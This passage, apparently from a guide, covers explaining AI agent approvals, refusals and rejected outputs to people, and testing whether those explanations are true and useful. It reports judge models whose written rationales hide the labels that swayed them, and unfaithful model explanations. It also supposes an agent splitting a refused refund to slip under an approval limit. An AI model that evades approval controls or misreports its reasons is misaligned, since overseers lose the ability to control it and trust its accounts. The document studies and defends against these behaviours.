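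Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people who saw the rearranged version approved violations 7.9 percentage points less often than people who saw the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. With each version, people approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Even with the best version, people approved almost a quarter of the violations. Approvers at work may do worse, because violations are usually much rarer than one request in two.

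The last version, with the fuller screen, also added about 17 seconds per decision compared with the short description, or 28 minutes for 100 requests. An airline can accept that delay for a few large refunds, but not for every search an agent makes.

Cloudscape's guidance also suggests making riskier actions take more effort to approve. It recommends an extra confirmation step for irreversible actions and advises against preselecting the approve button for risky ones, since a stray key press could trigger it. The guidance cites no studies. Its advice to state consequences agrees with the experiment, but its advice about buttons and confirmation is based on designers' experience and common sense.

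### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
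- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

The article does not require a person to approve every action, and it does not prescribe what an approval prompt should contain. It comes closest to requiring approval for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions apply in areas such as law enforcement and border control. The 2026 Omnibus changed the date from which the duty applies, as it did for Article 86.

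A recruitment agent would count as high-risk, though a refund agent probably would not. The recruitment agent's provider could hardly claim effective oversight if the overseer received only "This action requires approval", because that message doesn't help the overseer interpret the output or notice a mistake.

### When the approver refuses

A refusal also needs a reason that reaches both the agent and the requester. In Claude Code, a user can attach a comment to most answers. If the user chooses "No" and adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason and continues working, but a "No" without a comment in the main conversation stops the agent. A comment attached to "Yes" reaches the agent only after the action has run, so an approver can't use it to set a condition, and someone who wants to approve only part of a refund has to refuse and explain.

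GitLab's documentation says an agent whose request is rejected receives a "rejection signal" and may stop or try another approach. A rejection without a reason is risky if the agent continues. Suppose the supervisor refuses the €640 refund because the card company has already returned the money. An agent told only that the refund was refused might try two refunds of €320, each below the limit.

Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. The supervisor could write either of these:

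> Do not refund €640, because the customer has already taken the outbound flight. Refund the return flight only, which is €310.

> Do not pay any refund for this booking, because the card company has already returned the money.

The first reason leads to a refund that needs no approval, while the second rules out any refund for the booking. In the second case, the software should also block further payments, because the agent might ignore or misread the comment.

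The requester needs the same reason, worded for them. Cloudscape suggests that the agent acknowledge a refusal with a line such as "Got it, skipping that step", which confirms the decision but doesn't explain it. The airline could write to the customer, "A supervisor refused this refund because your card company has already returned the €640. If you have not received it, please reply and we will check." The software needs a separate field for any internal notes from the supervisor, for example about suspected fraud, so that the agent doesn't copy them into the message.

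When nobody answers an approval request, the explanation should not call that a refusal, because no one has considered the request. Cloudscape recommends stating what did not happen, as in "This request expired. Nothing was deployed." The requester then knows that asking again may work.

### The €640 approval in two messages

At 09:12 on Monday, the airline's software could send the supervisor this request:

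> Do you approve a refund of €640 to the card ending in 2208, which paid for the booking (call refund-0417)? We are asking because refunds over €500 need a supervisor (refund limit, version 7). The booking system shows a refundable fare of €640, and the customer has asked for a full refund. We have not checked whether the card company has already returned the money. The agent's explanation, which we have not verified, is "The fare is refundable, so I will refund the full amount." The payment leaves within a minute of approval, and we cannot recall it. You can approve this refund only, or refuse it and give a reason. If nobody decides by 18:00, the request expires and we pay nothing.

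At the same time, the software could send the customer this message:

> We have not paid your refund of €640 yet, because refunds over €500 need a supervisor's approval. A refunds supervisor will decide, usually within six hours, and we will write to you by 18:00 today even if they have not decided. If they approve the refund, the money will reach you in 5 to 10 working days. You do not need to do anything, and a second request would not speed this up. We would have paid a refund of €500 or less without this step.

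## Explaining why an output was rejected

In the refund run, the airline had already sent the money when the output check rejected the agent's first draft. An explanation of a rejected output should therefore begin with what the check rejected and which actions remain in effect.

How much detail an explanation can include depends on what rejected the output. A format check can usually identify the words that failed, while a classifier often supplies only a category and a number. A second model or a human reviewer can give reasons, but the model's reasons need more checking than they appear to.

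### Format checks and software tests

A format check compares an output with a written description of the form it must take. Suppose the airline requires every reply to include an arrival date in a separate field, and the agent enters "tomorrow". The check can report the field, the required form and the text it found.

A software test does much the same for code, by running it on a case with a known answer. If the test expects a refund of €310 and the agent's code returns €640, the report contains both amounts. For the arrival date, the airline could write:

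> The check rejected the draft because the "arrival date" field must contain a date, and the agent wrote "tomorrow". Any date written as year, month and day would pass this check.

The second sentence shows how little the check covers, since a wrong date would pass too. Similarly, a failed test proves only that the code and the test are inconsistent, and the mistake may be in the test.

When an agent's output is rejected, software often reports the failure to the agent and lets it try again. Anthropic's documentation for agent developers lists a separate result for a run that uses up its retries without producing output in the required format. The user may then receive nothing even though the agent has finished the task, so the explanation should cover both facts, for example "The agent paid the refund but could not write its report in the required format."

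### A score of 0.83 against a limit of 0.80

Suppose the airline replaces its written rule about arrival times with a classifier for misleading promises. The classifier scores each draft from 0 to 1, and the software rejects any that score 0.80 or more. The agent writes, "Thank you for your patience. We have sent your refund of €640. The money will be in your account within 24 hours. You will not have to do anything else." The draft scores 0.83, so the software rejects it.

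The draft contained a false promise, but the classifier's score does not establish that. The classifier received only the draft, so it could not compare the promised 24 hours with the bank's processing time. It learned from examples what misleading messages tend to look like, and a true message can look like that too.

A score of 0.83 means an 83% probability that the draft is misleading only if the classifier is calibrated. In that case, about 83 of every 100 drafts with that score are misleading and the other 17 are harmless. If nobody has tested the calibration, the score shows only that the classifier ranked this draft above one that scored 0.70.

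The limit is also part of the reason the draft was rejected. The airline would have sent the same draft if the limit had been 0.85. Whoever chose 0.80 decided how many harmless drafts the airline would reject to stop more of the misleading ones.

To find out what raised the score, an engineer can remove one sentence at a time and score the rest. The figures here are invented:

| Version of the draft | Score | Result |
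|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | 0.83 | Rejected |
| Without "Thank you for your patience." | 0.84 | Rejected |
| Without "We have sent your refund of €640." | 0.82 | Rejected |
| Without "The money will be in your account within 24 hours." | 0.46 | Accepted |
| Without "You will not have to do anything else." | 0.78 | Accepted |

The sentence about 24 hours matters most, because removing it lowers the score by 0.37. Removing the last sentence lowers the score by only 0.05, but that still brings the draft under the limit, which it had exceeded by 0.03. An engineer who tried removing the last sentence first and stopped there would blame a harmless remark and send the customer the false promise about 24 hours.

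The engineer still doesn't know whether the classifier reacts to false promises or to any firm promise. Replacing the sentence helps answer that. Suppose "The money will be in your account within 10 working days" brings the score to 0.81, and "Bank processing usually takes 5 to 10 working days" brings it to 0.44. The check rejects the first replacement although it is true, so firm wording is enough for a rejection. The airline can now write:

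> A classifier scored this draft 0.83 for misleading promises, and we reject drafts that score 0.80 or more. The sentence about 24 hours raised the score most. Without it, the draft scores 0.46. The classifier does not check whether a promise is true.

A classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so the engineer needs to test each version of the draft only once, provided that they use the same classifier version that rejected the original. If the draft might make the same promise twice, the engineer also has to remove sentences in pairs, which takes six more runs for a four-sentence draft.

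### What a judging model's rationale is worth

A second model used as a judge can write a rationale such as "The draft promises the money within 24 hours, which the refund policy does not support." This is far more helpful than a score, and anyone can check the claim against the draft and the policy. The rationale also implies that this problem caused the rejection, but researchers have found good reason to doubt such causal claims.

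*The Silent Judge* (2025) tested judges by adding irrelevant labels to the answers they compared. The answers came from ELI5, which asks for simple explanations, and LitBench, a set of creative writing. In one test, the researchers labelled one answer new (2025) and the other old (1950), then swapped the labels. A judge that considered only quality would have kept its verdict, because the texts stayed the same. On LitBench, the swap shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% towards the answer labelled new, and Gemini's by 4%.

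Labels about the author also affected the judges' choices. The judges preferred answers labelled as human-written to those labelled as a language model's, and put answers of unknown origin last. On ELI5, where "expert" was also a label, they favoured it over "human". The written justifications never mentioned the labels.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extended the test to six kinds of label: an answer's origin and date, and its author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. Judges rarely acknowledged a label, even when their verdicts changed sharply with it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changed the labels on summaries and found that judges frequently wrote rationales to fit the new labels. A structured reasoning prompt and one other method reduced this significantly. How much they would help elsewhere is uncertain, because the study covered only summaries and did not report confidence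 intervals or variation between repeated runs.

The task may partly account for this omission, since a judge asked to explain which answer is better will naturally write about the answers. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the 16% is a poor estimate for a current judge. A company can measure its own judge by swapping labels in the same way.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* lists other known biases, including preferences for answers in a certain position, for longer answers and for the judge's own writing. This last preference matters to an airline that uses the same model to write and judge replies.

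The simplest precaution is to remove names, dates and other irrelevant labels before the judge reads the draft. An engineer can then correct only the sentence that the rationale blames and submit the draft several more times. If the judge still rejects most of the corrected copies, something else is wrong with the draft or the judge. Without that test, the most the airline can truthfully write is:

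> A second model rejected this draft. Its stated reason was that the draft promises the money within 24 hours. We checked the policy, and that promise is wrong. We have not tested whether the promise caused the rejection.

### Asking a human reviewer

A human reviewer can answer follow-up questions, say whether a new wording would be acceptable, and change the decision. But the reviewer's explanation can still be wrong, even if it is sincere. In Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, people who compared identical stockings gave sincere but incorrect reasons for their choices.

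Reviewers also forget, so the software should ask them to mark the passage and enter a reason when they reject a draft. If they can choose "other" from a menu, the record may end up with less information than a format check would have left. Reviewers should also write their reason before they see a judging model's rationale, because otherwise they may simply repeat it. A good record supports a message like this:

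> A reviewer rejected this draft and marked the sentence "The money will be in your account within 24 hours." Her reason was "The bank needs up to 10 working days." She has confirmed that the draft can go out once you correct that sentence.

### Explained rejections in content moderation

Few studies have examined how explanations of an agent's rejected drafts affect people. Social networks have been rejecting posts for much longer, and researchers have studied Reddit in particular, where moderators often give the reason for a removal in a public comment. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act now requires social networks in the EU to give such reasons.

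In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Using regression models, they found that removal explanations were associated with lower odds of a user's later posts being removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. The explanations were not assigned at random, so moderators may have given more of them to users who were likely to improve anyway.

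In a companion study from the same year, *Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?*, Jhaver and other colleagues surveyed 907 users a few hours after a removal. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it had happened. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) argues that better explanations could also reduce moderators' work over time.

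The largest recent study compares different kinds of explanation with each other. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, collected 11.8 million moderation events from 2021 to 2025, involving 9.3 million users. They sorted the accounts that posted the explanations into bots, shared accounts of a moderation team, and moderators' personal accounts. They then estimated how likely each user was to have reacted in one of three ways:

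- self-censorship, a fall in posting steeper than that of 95% of users
- resistance, an unusually high rate of further removals
- compliance, the absence of both

Users complied most and self-censored least when the explanation came from a bot. They withdrew most after messages from shared team accounts, which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to those accounts being impersonal. That reason is hard to reconcile with the good results for bots, which are hardly more personal. Differences in resistance were probably too small to matter, since most users in every group had no further removals.

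The comparison has other weaknesses. Bots may handle simpler violations, such as a missing tag in a title, which users can easily correct. The researchers identified bots by looking for "bot" or "auto" in the account name. Their definition of compliance also includes people who continue to break the rules without getting caught. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that users who keep posting after an explanation may have accepted the rule or found a way around it.

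In routine cases, elaborate explanations and direct personal address were associated with less resistance, but for serious violations they could backfire. Of 480 such interactions between wording and circumstances, 33 remained significant after correction for the number of tests, so any one of them is a poor basis for a company's message templates. Earlier research that Zhou and colleagues cite supports the simpler approach of giving the specific reason, since sending people to general community guidelines made moderation seem less fair.

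Explaining the rules before people write may work better than explaining a rejection afterward. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) tested software that shows Reddit users the relevant rules while they draft a post. Users with this guidance had 34.9% fewer posts removed by Reddit's automatic moderator than a control group. They submitted 13.0% fewer posts, but the number that stayed up rose by 5.8% (95% interval 0.6% to 11.2%).

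Removals by human moderators did not fall significantly overall. Among users who submitted a post, these removals rose by 17.7%, perhaps because posts that the automatic moderator would have caught now reached a person. Guidance seems to help most with rules that software can check.

These results concern Reddit users, who wrote the rejected posts and can write better ones. In an agent workflow, their closest equivalent is the engineer who maintains the agent, or the agent itself when it gets another attempt. The results apply less well when the explanation is for a customer, who had no part in writing the draft and can't improve it.

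### When the model refuses the request

Sometimes the model declines the request or a classifier stops the answer, so there is no draft to reject. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases by what the programmer receives. If a classifier stops the answer, the response carries a "refusal" marker. If the input fails a validation check, the software returns an error. If the model declines, its refusal arrives as ordinary text.

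An engineer who searches the record only for errors will miss both kinds of refusal, since a response stopped by a classifier counts as successful. Searching for the marker finds those responses but not the model's own refusals. Neither search is enough to show that the model has never refused such a request.

Anthropic now reports more about these classifiers than it used to. According to Anthropic's guide in September 2025, the response included no refusal message, so programmers had to write one for their users. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says the response now names a policy category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and adds a sentence of explanation. The response gives no score and does not identify the passage that triggered the classifier.

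The sentence adds little to the category. In Anthropic's example for "cyber", the request "could enable cyber harm", while an example from AWS for the same category refers to restrictions under Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic warns that the wording is not stable and that harmless work can trigger every harm category. If a refusal fits none of the named categories, both the category and the sentence are empty. A truthful message to a biologist would be:

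> A safety classifier stopped this answer and assigned your request to the category "biological harm". The classifier sometimes assigns harmless research to this category. We do not know which part of your request triggered the classifier.

Anthropic's classifiers can decline a request for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer, including a request for a "reasoning" field in a tool call. This category of refusal affects anyone who tries to explain an agent. For example, an airline that added such a field to its decision records could cause refusals in runs that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic suggests asking instead for a short explanation, the evidence for a result or a summary of the actions taken. It also offers summaries of the model's reasoning through a separate setting.

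A refusal can also be invisible to the user. Programmers can have another Claude model answer when the requested one declines. That response names the model that answered and marks the handover. For about an hour afterward, requests in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute, and the responses have no refusal marker because no model declined those requests. If a user asks why the answers got worse halfway through a conversation, the reason may be a refusal several messages earlier.

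### What developers want their models to say

The companies' published rules for their models emphasize admitting a refusal more than justifying it. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 description of how it wants Claude to behave, says Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, "even if it can't say why", so that they can look for help elsewhere. Claude may withhold its reasons when that seems prudent, but it must not deliberately give a worse answer while implying that it is doing its best.

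In one of Anthropic's examples, an airline instructs Claude not to discuss the current weather. Anthropic supposes that the airline wants to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice on delays. Claude should follow the instruction and tell customers who ask about the weather that it can't discuss it. It should not present the supposed reason as fact, because the airline never gave a reason. If the airline wants customers to hear the reason, it has to include it in the instructions.

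Under a similar rule in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model that can't fulfil an instruction should say so and follow the remaining instructions, or refuse if it can't proceed, though it must still protect privileged information. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the document on 18 August 2026. Users and programmers can see at most a summary of some OpenAI models' reasoning, so the person who has to explain a refusal may not be able to see the reasoning behind it.

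Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow these documents, so a rule that the model should admit a refusal is not evidence that it did so in a particular run.

The refusals people like best can conflict with openness. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Mingqian Zheng and colleagues had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Partial answers, which gave general information without usable details, reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. But a partial answer can hide that the model has left something out. In its constitution, Anthropic specifically objects to watered-down answers that don't tell the user why. A company can avoid the conflict by adding a sentence to the partial answer about what is missing, such as "I can explain how refunds work in general, but I can't discuss the fraud check on your account."

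### The rejected draft in the refund run

The airline's actual check was a written rule that compared the promised 24 hours with the bank's 5 to 10 working days. This is the easiest kind to explain, and an engineer who asks about the draft could receive this answer:

> The output check rejected the agent's first reply because it promised the money within 24 hours, but bank processing takes 5 to 10 working days. The refund had already been sent at 14:30, and the rejection did not affect it. The customer received only the corrected second reply. The record does not show where the agent got the 24-hour figure.

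The customer doesn't normally need to hear about the rejected draft. It never reached them, it didn't delay the payment, and they have nothing to correct. Mentioning it would suggest that something had gone wrong with the refund. If the customer asks whether the airline checks its agent's messages, the airline should answer truthfully.

The answer changes if the rejection affected the customer. If every draft fails and the case waits two days for an employee, the customer should learn why there has been no reply and that the refund has already gone out. They also need a correction if they saw the false promise. Some systems display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a check can reject text that is already on the customer's screen. Deleting it without comment would leave the customer expecting the money the next day. The airline should write:

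> You may have seen part of an earlier reply promising that your refund would arrive within 24 hours. That was a mistake. We sent the refund on Monday, and your bank needs 5 to 10 working days to process it.

The engineer should also look for the same rejection in other runs. If the check rejects the same promise in 30 of 100 refund runs, the agent's instructions probably don't include the bank's processing time. Adding it would be like showing Reddit users a rule before they post, and the engineer can look at the next hundred runs to see whether the rejections have stopped.

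## Testing whether an explanation is true and useful

An explanation can be clear and polite and still be false, or be true and help nobody. A company can check both with four tests, in this order:

| Test | Question | Reasonable pass mark | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Does the run record support every claim, and does the explanation include a cause that an engineer planted? | No false claims, and every planted rule identified | A plausible reason that played no part |
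| Prediction | Can readers work out what the system would do in a slightly different case? | Readers do clearly better than people who know only the outcome | Readers become more confident but no more accurate |
| Action | Do readers correct the request, appeal or wait, whichever is right? | Nine readers in ten take the right step | Readers repeat a request that a rule will block again |
| Reliance | Do people accept right outcomes and reject wrong ones more often with the explanation? | They accept fewer wrong outcomes and no fewer right ones | They accept more of both |

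Truth comes first because a false explanation can pass some of the other tests. If the airline blamed the five-hour wait on a bank check that never happened, the customer would still respond sensibly by waiting.

### Truth

A reviewer who did not write the explanation should split it into single claims. For example, "Refunds over €500 need this approval, and yours was €640" contains two claims. The reviewer looks for an entry in the run record that supports each one. If no entry does, the writer has to label the claim as unconfirmed or remove it. The reviewer then finds the step in the record that settled the outcome and checks that the explanation includes it. Without this second check, a message that made several true statements about the search for the booking but never mentioned the approval would pass.

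This comparison can't reveal a cause that is missing from the record, so an engineer should also plant a known cause and check whether the explanation reports it. In a test copy of the workflow, the engineer could lower the approval limit from €500 to €300 and request a refund of €400. The explanation should give the €300 limit. The engineer can also add a decoy, such as a note about the customer's seat, which the explanation should leave out. If the planted item is meant to influence the model, the engineer first has to confirm that it does, because a correct explanation would omit a hint that had no effect.

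When the cause of a behaviour is unknown, an engineer can change a suspected cause and run the case again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. One model looks for unexpected behaviour in another model's responses, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short program and gave the wrong range for a function that picks random numbers. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b", so the names had misled it. In another case, a model told to respond with "NO other text" made up a file name for a tool call. Without that instruction, it reported that the file was missing.

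Karvonen and colleagues counted a suspected cause as real if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. An engineer could use the same limits and treat anything in between as undecided. An investigation cost about $1 to $2 in model use. Three tools that read the model's activations did not help a second model predict the results of the edits, so they could not replace running the edits.

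A method that passes tests with planted causes may still fail with natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. The engineer should therefore vary what they plant and test some real cases.

### Prediction

A reader who understands why the refund waited should be able to predict whether a refund of €480 would also wait. Researchers use the term counterfactual simulatability for how well an explanation helps someone predict the system's behaviour on a changed input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) traces the general idea to a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, and describes an easier version, forward simulation, in which people use the explanation to predict the output for a given input.

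The test needs two groups. One learns only the outcome, and the other also reads the explanation. Both predict what would happen in several new cases, some with the same outcome and some with a different one, so that repeating the original outcome doesn't earn a good score. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

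(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If 60% of predictions are right without the explanation and 80% are right with it, the explanation gives half the possible improvement (0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5).

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors. The models answered questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then used the explanations to predict how the original models would answer similar questions. The explanations achieved between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy, depending on the model. But about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and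 explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to make the car swerve.

These results are encouraging, but they are only limited evidence that the models were reporting their own reasons. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the replacements still achieved 28% to 33% of the possible improvement. The model's own explanations did only 2 to 4 percentage points better. Most of the benefit apparently came from reading any sensible argument for the answer.

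People benefited much less in a small study. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to changed questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though part of that may come from seeing each question twice. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the changed question. In the refund example, that means stating the €500 limit rather than referring to "our refund policy".

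A company should be careful about using a model in place of human readers. In Hong and Roth's study, a model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. How well explanations work also depends on the task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries but had much more room for improvement with medical suggestions.

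When a written rule determined the decision, the pass mark can be high, because almost everyone who reads about the €500 limit should get the €480 case right. For a model's own choices, a more realistic aim is that people who read the explanation do clearly better than the group without one.

### Action

The action test needs cases with different right answers. The airline could use three:

- The fare really is €640, so the customer should wait.
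- The software has misread a fare of €460 as €640, so the customer should correct it.
- A supervisor has refused the refund because the card company already returned the money, but the customer's card statement shows no such payment, so the customer should appeal.

Each reader receives one explanation, the matching booking or card statement, and a working copy of the airline's reply form. The tester records what the reader does and whether that action works. Common failures include sending the same request again, splitting the refund to avoid the limit, and writing to a team that can't change the decision. A message that always ends with "You do not need to do anything" would pass the first case and fail the other two.

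Asking readers whether an explanation is useful is a poor substitute for testing it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), people rated how actionable a model's answers were on a seven-point scale. Adding an explanation raised the average rating of correct answers from 2.56 to 5.14, and that of wrong answers almost as much, from 2.91 to 5.32.

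### Reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. To measure it, the tester has to include mistakes on purpose. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a model's answers and checked how much of it ended up in the work participants handed in. The airline could give supervisors 20 refund requests, 10 of which should be refused, and show the explanations to only half of the supervisors.

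The tester should measure how often people follow the system when it is right and when it is wrong separately, because overall accuracy can rise even if people get no better at noticing mistakes. Suppose a system is right in 75 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and an explanation makes people follow it 10 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong. They gain 7.5 correct decisions and lose 2.5, so their accuracy rises by 5 points. Similarly, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved their accuracy by making them follow the advice more often, not by helping them spot its errors.

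### Evidence that explanations increase acceptance of wrong answers

This problem predates today's language models. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree more with an AI system's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. The same year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported that making people think harder before they accept advice can reduce over-reliance. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that people tend to rate methods that do this less favourably. A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further.

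Experiments with language models have mostly found the same pattern. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. A smaller study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), used maths and science problems that participants mostly could not solve themselves. It had five groups of 25 people. One group read an argument for the model's answer, and another read arguments for and against it.

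| Study | What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| | An explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| | Sources only | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| | An explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| | An argument for the answer | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% |

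In both studies, a one-sided explanation made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, which is probably why participants without help accepted more wrong answers than right ones.

The results of Palod and colleagues are less certain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could be chance. They define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and claim that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces increased it. But the group without explanations had the most false trust, at 47.3%. One-sided explanations led people to accept slightly more wrong answers, but also many more right ones.

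Participants also found the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the model's own reasoning. A different model had written those arguments after the answer existed, so surveys that ask readers whether an explanation helped can favor one that played no part in producing the answer.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain amount. People followed the AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, but their accuracy did not improve. In an unplanned analysis, much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. Explanations written to be more persuasive did not improve accuracy either.

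### Explanations with no information in them

Some explanations increase acceptance without giving a real reason. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes work by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who introduced the idea of such "placebic" information in 1978. They found that people noticed when there was no explanation, but accepted an uninformative one when the inconvenience was small. They proposed that people consider the content of a reason carefully only when something prompts them to.

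Claude Code's "This command requires approval" is an explanation of this kind, and so is "Your refund is on hold because it needs further processing." Microsoft's *Make clear why the system did what it did*, a guideline for AI product designers, warns that the "mere presence" of an explanation increases trust and may cause over-reliance. It recommends offering explanations, but judiciously.

A company can measure this effect by adding to the reliance test a third group that reads an explanation about as long as the real one but with no information in it. If that group accepts as many refunds as the group with the real explanation, the real explanation's content is not affecting their decisions.

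### When explanations help

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a large benefit from explanations on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They chose questions so that the AI was right 60% of the time. Participants who saw only the AI's answer agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its mistakes. For those who also saw an explanation from the language model, these figures were 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone. Each group had only 20 people, and even the best group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

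The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing part of a pattern. Participants who read a language model's explanation corrected only 16.2% of its mistakes, the lowest rate of any group with AI support, although the differences between these groups were not statistically significant. In a separate study of 27 people solving the same kind of puzzle, explanations increased confidence but not accuracy.

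The difference probably depends on whether readers can check the explanation. An LSAT question contains every fact needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of the argument against the text. Readers have a much harder time comparing a written description with a pattern of shapes, or checking a claim about human anatomy from memory. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance depends more on whether they can verify a claim independently than on whether they receive an explanation.

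Sources helped in Kim and colleagues' study for a similar reason, though people clicked on them only about 28% of the time even when there was no explanation to read. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, for example by saying that Brazil has over two thirds of South America's population and then giving figures that add up to about half. An editor who tidies up a model's explanation can therefore remove the only clue that the answer is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the 208 participants in a fact-checking experiment found the underlying evidence more useful than anything else, whether or not the AI was right.

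Explanations can make people less accepting of a system. Winikoff found that full explanations reduced trust, and cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which people given explanations were less likely to follow a system's recommendation.

Most of these experiments tested arguments that an answer was correct. An explanation of a blocked export reports what happened, so its effects may be smaller or larger. Even so, the experiments are another reason to show the supervisor the fare and the booking next to the agent's reasons.

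### An audit of 200 explanations

The four tests take place before release. Afterwards, the airline can have people check a random sample of the explanations it has sent against the run records. Vineis and colleagues found that judging models can be far more lenient than people, so a model can't do this check alone.

Suppose reviewers find 12 wrong explanations in a sample of 200. The error rate in the sample is 6%, but the rate among all the airline's explanations could be higher or lower. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range. For an error rate p in a sample of n, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

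[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.06 and n = 200, the Wilson interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. The airline therefore can't claim that fewer than one explanation in ten is wrong, even though the error rate in the sample is only 6%. The simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 2.7% to 9.3%, but it works badly when errors are rare. If reviewers find no errors, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval for no errors in 20 explanations goes up to 16%.

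The overall rate can also hide a serious problem with one kind of check. The 12 errors might be distributed like this:

| Check | Explanations | Wrong | Error rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rule | 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| Approval | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 0.7% to 8.7% |
| Output check | 20 | 9 | 45% | 26% to 66% |
| All | 200 | 12 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |

Explanations of rejected outputs make up only a tenth of the sample, but almost half of them are wrong. If the airline reported only the overall error rate of 6%, an engineer might spend weeks on small improvements to the other two kinds. In the next audit, the reviewers should take about the same number of explanations from each kind of check. To calculate an overall rate from that sample, they have to weight each kind by how often it occurs in practice.

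### Signs of failure in use

Some problems show up in everyday data before the next audit. One sign is a large share of decisions with the reason "other". If supervisors choose it for 40% of refusals, the software has no reason to put in those customers' messages. Reading 50 of those cases will usually show which reasons are missing from the menu.

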